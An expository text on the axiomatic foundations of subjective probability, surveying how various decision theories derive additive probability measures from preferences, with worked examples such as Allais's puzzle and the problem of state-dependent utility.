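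*Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) shows that de Finetti's result on coherent prices, Anscombe and Aumann's theorem and the theory of arbitrage in finance are mathematically the same result. Each reduces to Cauchy's equation, F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y). For de Finetti's betting bank, the equation means that two tickets bought together cost the sum of their separate prices.

### Dropping the compound lotteries

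An act that pays a lottery resolves in two stages, a race and then a spin of the wheel. Sarin and Wakker removed the second stage. Their acts pay only prizes, and the wheel produces separate lotteries, which the person ranks together with the acts. They assume that her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that she ranks the lotteries by expected utility. They also assume that she likes a bet no more than its better prize for certain and no less than its worse prize for certain.

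Two further axioms connect the race with the wheel. Their additivity axiom concerns incompatible race events H and H′ and incompatible wheel events R and R′. If H is as probable as R, and H′ is as probable as R′, then H∪H′ is as probable as R∪R′. Bernstein had adopted this rule for equal probabilities in 1917, and here it is applied across the race and the wheel. Under their other axiom, an act is exactly as good as a lottery that gives each prize on a wheel event as probable as the race event on which the act gives it.

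Suppose bets on Alba, Berta and Carla tie with bets on sectors covering 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the wheel, respectively. An act that pays a bicycle if Alba wins, a radio if Berta wins and nothing if Carla wins is then as good as a lottery that gives those results with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If the bicycle has utility 1, the radio 0.6 and nothing 0, both have expected utility 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.61. Continuity ensures that a bet on any event ties with a bet on some sector. Since bets on larger sectors are better, only one size of sector can tie with a given event, so the event's probability is unique.

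This version also does not require the person to rank every conceivable assignment of prizes to events. But Sarin and Wakker assume additivity almost outright, whereas Anscombe and Aumann derive it from mixture independence. People with Ellsberg's preferences directly violate Sarin and Wakker's additivity axiom.

### Finite states without a wheel

Other authors used finitely many states and no physical probabilities, relying instead on a rich set of prizes, as Ramsey had. Gul's key assumptions in *Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States* (1992) are continuity and an analogue of mixture independence.

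Gul's axiom uses an event instead of a wheel to mix payoffs. If a person is indifferent between 40 euros for certain and a bet that pays 100 euros if Alba wins and nothing otherwise, the 40 euros can stand for a mixture of 100 and 0. In the same way, she can replace each payoff of an act f with the sure sum she finds as good as a bet that gives that payoff if Alba wins and the corresponding payoff of a third act h if Alba loses. She then does the same to an act g, using the same h. The axiom requires her to rank the two new acts as she ranked f and g. It plays the same role for sums of money as mixture independence does for lotteries, and so leads to additive probabilities. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) shows that mixture continuity can replace one of Gul's other axioms.

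Hens (1992), in *A Note on Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States*, stayed closer to Savage. If preferences are smooth, satisfy the sure-thing principle, and rank prizes the same way in every state, as Savage required, then the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state. This gives additivity but does not separate probability from taste. Hens therefore considered a person who has the same amount of money in every state, and asked how much she would need to gain if Berta wins to make up for losing a cent if Alba wins. His extra axiom requires that this rate not depend on the amount she starts with. If she always needs 4/3 of a cent, her probability that Alba wins is 4/3 times her probability that Berta wins.

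A third approach requires measurements of utility to agree with one another. Suppose raising the payoff if Alba wins from 10 to 20 euros exactly offsets some disadvantage elsewhere, and raising it from 20 to 35 euros offsets the same disadvantage. The two increases then have equal utility, and they should also be equal when measured with payoffs received if Berta wins. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013) calls this requirement tradeoff consistency. With a form of continuity and the usual conditions on preferences, it yields subjective expected utility for finite and infinite sets of states, without any coins. But an experiment using such measurements found that people's weights for events were not additive.

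### A measure without expected utility

Savage's sure-thing principle has stronger consequences than additivity, and many people reject some of them. The best-known example is Maurice Allais's puzzle. In it, a lottery has 100 equally likely tickets, and the acts pay the following amounts in millions of dollars.

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 1 |
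| g | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| f′ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| g′ | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Some people prefer f to g because f is certain to make them rich, but prefer g′ to f′. The two pairs differ only in the amount that both acts in a pair pay on tickets 12 to 100, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle and expected utility. Neth (2023) points out in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* that such people still seem to have probabilities, and presumably use them to make these choices.

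According to Kopylov (2003), this puzzle motivated Machina and Schmeidler's theory in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992). They gave up the sure-thing principle and strengthened Savage's P4. Their stronger axiom concerns two acts that differ only on two incompatible events, A and B. One act gives the better of two prizes on A and the worse on B, and the other act reverses them. The axiom requires that the choice between the acts depend neither on which two prizes are involved nor on what the acts give outside A and B.

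The additivity postulate follows directly. If both acts pay the worse prize everywhere else, the person chooses between a bet on A and a bet on B. If they pay the better prize on C, she chooses between bets on A∪C and B∪C, and the axiom requires her to make the same choice. When A and B overlap, one applies the axiom to the parts they do not share. Savage's P6 again makes the measure unique.

Allais's preferences are compatible with this axiom because neither pair of acts merely swaps two prizes between two events. Ellsberg's preferences violate it because changing the payoff on yellow reverses the choice between red and black. Under this theory, only Ellsberg's objection to the sure-thing principle also conflicts with additivity.

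Machina and Schmeidler's theory still requires that preferences be complete and respect stochastic dominance. One act stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it is at least as likely as the other to give something at least as good as that prize. Within these limits, a person may combine probabilities and prizes by rules other than expected utility. *Bayes Without Bernoulli* derives probabilities in a similar way, using Anscombe and Aumann's wheel.

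### Fewer events and constant acts

Savage assumed that unions of infinitely many events are themselves events. He also assumed that for every consequence there is a constant act, which produces that consequence in every state. For example, some act must produce a refreshing swim even in states where there is no water.

In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018), the philosophers Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that an ordinary algebra of events is enough for Savage's theory. For acts with finitely many consequences, two constant acts are also enough, provided the person does not consider them equally good. These two acts fix the scale of utility, and she can value other consequences on the events where they are possible. The additivity postulate still comes from P2, and P6 still makes the measure unique. Abdellaoui and Wakker credit Kopylov (2007) with an earlier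 extension of Savage's theorem to algebras.

### Measuring events like lengths

Abdellaoui and Wakker kept P1 to P5 and replaced P6 with two weaker conditions. The Archimedean condition excludes infinite sequences of incompatible, equally probable events that are not null. Solvability applies when an act is worse than another act g but would be better than g if it paid a better prize on all of an event B. It requires that paying the better prize on only some part of B would make the act exactly as good as g.

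A person can then use a small event A as a measuring rod. As long as the states she has not yet used are together at least as probable as A, solvability lets her cut off a part that ties with A. By the Archimedean condition, she must eventually stop, with n copies of A and a remainder less probable than A. If an event E ranks above k copies but not above k + 1, then

k/(n + 1) ≤ P(E) ≤ (k + 1)/n.

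For example, with 99 copies and k = 30, P(E) lies between 0.300 and 0.313. If the events have no atoms, progressively smaller rods narrow the interval to a single number.

The method rests on a lemma about addition that the mathematician Otto Hölder published in 1901. The lemma applies to quantities that can be added in any order, such as lengths. Real numbers can represent these quantities if adding the same quantity to any two others never changes which is larger, and if enough copies of any positive quantity exceed any other. The first condition has the same form as de Finetti's additivity postulate, and the second corresponds to the Archimedean condition. Events are harder to add than lengths because they may overlap, but solvability ensures that there are copies that do not overlap.

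Savage's postulates imply both of the new conditions, but the new conditions do not imply Savage's postulates. For instance, they allow an algebra in which every probability is rational, and they allow bets on a fair die. They do not cover a race with a favourite, because if some event is indivisible, solvability requires the possibilities to split into equally probable atoms. It also then allows only two levels of prize. The theory does not require countable additivity, but one extra condition on preferences guarantees it.

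### A redundant postulate

P3 requires a person to rank prizes the same way whatever event she receives them on. Abdellaoui and Wakker report that Lorenz Hartmann published a proof in 2020 that P3 is redundant in Savage's full theory. The proof depends on P7, which Savage added to handle acts with infinitely many consequences.

An example shows how P7 can replace P3. Suppose a person prefers an umbrella to a sun hat if it rains, and the hat to the umbrella if it is dry. By P2, she prefers "umbrella if it rains, hat if it is dry" to either item for certain. Suppose she also likes having the umbrella for certain at least as much as having the hat. The umbrella is then at least as good as each consequence of the mixed act, so P7 requires it to be at least as good as the mixed act, which contradicts her preference. P4 excludes another case, in which she cares which of the two items she gets only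 if it rains, but cares about other prizes in dry weather too, because her choice between a bet on dry weather and a bet on the impossible event would depend on the prizes.

P7 already includes the requirement in P3, so Hartmann's result does not make Savage's theory less demanding. Theories limited to acts with finitely many consequences usually omit P7, so they still need P3.

### Probabilities for people with incomplete preferences

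Neth asked how little one must assume about a person's preferences to obtain a single measure. His axioms concern only bets. The person must prefer some prize to another, rank all bets that share the same two prizes, and rank the events in the same way whichever two prizes she uses. She must also never prefer a bet to getting its better prize for certain, or prefer getting its worse prize for certain to the bet. An axiom called Alternative Prize serves as the additivity condition. It requires that if she prefers a bet on A to a bet on B, she still does when both bets also pay on an event C that is incompatible with both A and B. Savage's P6, restricted to bets, makes the measure unique.

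Alternative Prize is hardly more than the additivity postulate expressed in bets, so it gives a sceptic no new reason to accept the postulate. But Neth's theorem shows how much else one can drop. A person may be unable to compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star, or one complicated portfolio with another. She may even choose dominated options, as many people do. Neth cites an experiment with these two lotteries:

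| Lottery | Chances of each prize |
|---|---|
| first | 5% of $12, 5% of $14, 90% of $96 |
| second | 10% of $12, 5% of $90, 85% of $96 |

The first option gives at least as high a chance of reaching any amount, yet most subjects chose the second. Machina and Schmeidler's theory cannot attribute subjective probabilities to people who choose this way, but Neth's can. Neth's theory also explains how advice to maximize expected utility can be useful. Such advice would be useless if only people who already maximize expected utility had measurable probabilities. Under Neth's theory, an adviser can find a person's probabilities from simple bets and use them to help her with harder choices.

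Neth still requires the person to compare any two events. In 1962 Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, drops it from Anscombe and Aumann's theory, in a setting where acts lead to quantum measurements instead of lotteries. The representation is then a family of probabilities, each paired with a quantum state for evaluating the measurements. The person prefers one act to another only when it ranks higher under every pair in the family.

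With ordinary payoffs, a family might give Alba every probability from 0.40 to 0.45, much like Koopman's lower and upper limits. Additivity holds for each member, but no single measure describes her opinions. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that a single utility function that is the same in every state would rank all the prizes, so if she also cannot rank them all, the family must include more than one utility function.

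Duarte found that incompleteness also weakens the assumption that prizes compare the same way in every state. The preferences in her model include only the comparisons on which all members of the family agree, so they can satisfy this assumption even if some members do not. She had to impose a stronger condition on the members themselves to separate probability from value.

### When a prize is worth more in one state than in another

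The main objection to uniqueness applies to that separation even when preferences are complete. Suppose one person considers two states equally probable and values every prize the same in both. Another considers the second state three times as probable as the first, but assigns every prize 2 times the first person's utility in the first state and 2/3 of it in the second. Both people have the same preferences, so those preferences don't determine a single probability measure.

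| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| first person's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| multiplier of utility | 1 | 1 |
| probability × multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second person's probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| multiplier of utility | 2 | 2/3 |
| probability × multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose an act's prizes have ordinary utilities of 6 in the first state and 2 in the second. The first person values the act at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. For the second person, the utilities become 12 and 4/3, so the value is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4/3 = 4. The two people assign equal values to every act, so they always make the same choices.

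In general, if p is the measure that a theorem derives and q is any other measure that gives positive probability to the same states, then

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) = q₁(p₁/q₁)u(x₁) + … + qₙ(pₙ/qₙ)u(xₙ),

where the sums run over the states with positive probability. Choices reveal only the products of probability and utility. The theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann prove that just one measure fits a utility function that is the same in every state. They do not prove that the person's utility is in fact the same in every state. Their axioms cannot settle this, because multiplying all utilities in a state by the same positive number does not change how prizes rank there. *The shape of incomplete preferences* accordingly finds the same arbitrariness in both definitions of subjective probability.

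Later choices do not distinguish the two people either. If there are more than two states and both people learn that some are impossible, the products for the remaining states keep the same proportions, so the two still choose alike.

The objection also applies to de Finetti's argument from sacrifices, which ranks events by what a person would give up for a fixed advantage V. The second person would give up as much for V in the first state as in the second, so de Finetti would rank the two states as equally probable, although she considers the second three times as probable as the first. This ranking satisfies the additivity postulate, and if she adds a lottery whose tickets have no effect on the value of V, it yields the single measure (0.5, 0.5). Additivity and a richness condition therefore neither reveal nor correct the ranking's failure to represent her beliefs.

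Changing the prize V reveals the problem only when the multipliers differ between prizes. They differ for the homeowner, who violates P4 by ranking "flood" differently when the prize is money than when it is a garden party. If a flood multiplied the value of every prize by the same factor, changing V would not reveal the problem.

Savage described consequences so fully that their value no longer depends on the state, as in his example of the bathing suit at the picnic. But "a hundred euros in a flooded house" cannot occur in a state without a flood, so a constant act that yields it in every state is impossible to imagine. Gaifman and Liu's version reduces this difficulty because it needs only two constant acts. Those two must still differ in value by the same amount in every state, and no choice among acts can confirm that they do.

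One can also accept the measure as a convention. Neth uses the term "constructivism" for the view that probabilities are only a way of describing preferences. A constructivist can choose the description in which utility does not vary, and then (0.5, 0.5) is correct by definition. This convention is harmless as long as the numbers serve only to predict or guide the person's own choices, but it would mislead an insurer who asks the homeowner how probable a flood is, because her answer would mix her expectations with her need for money.

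Some theories let utility vary from state to state instead. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999) requires only that more money be better in every state, and allows the size of the benefit to differ between states. This theory describes the homeowner's preferences well, but without further information it cannot separate the probability from the utility in each product.

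That information can come from outside her choices. According to what Neth calls realism about comparative probability, a person's judgments that one event is more probable than another are psychological facts, and bets only measure them. An observer can then look for prizes whose value plausibly does not depend on the event, such as a small sum for a spectator with no stake in the race, or can simply ask her which event she finds more probable. This reply means abandoning the attempt to define probability by choices alone. It does not affect de Finetti's four postulates, because they concern the relation "at least as probable as" and do not mention prizes.
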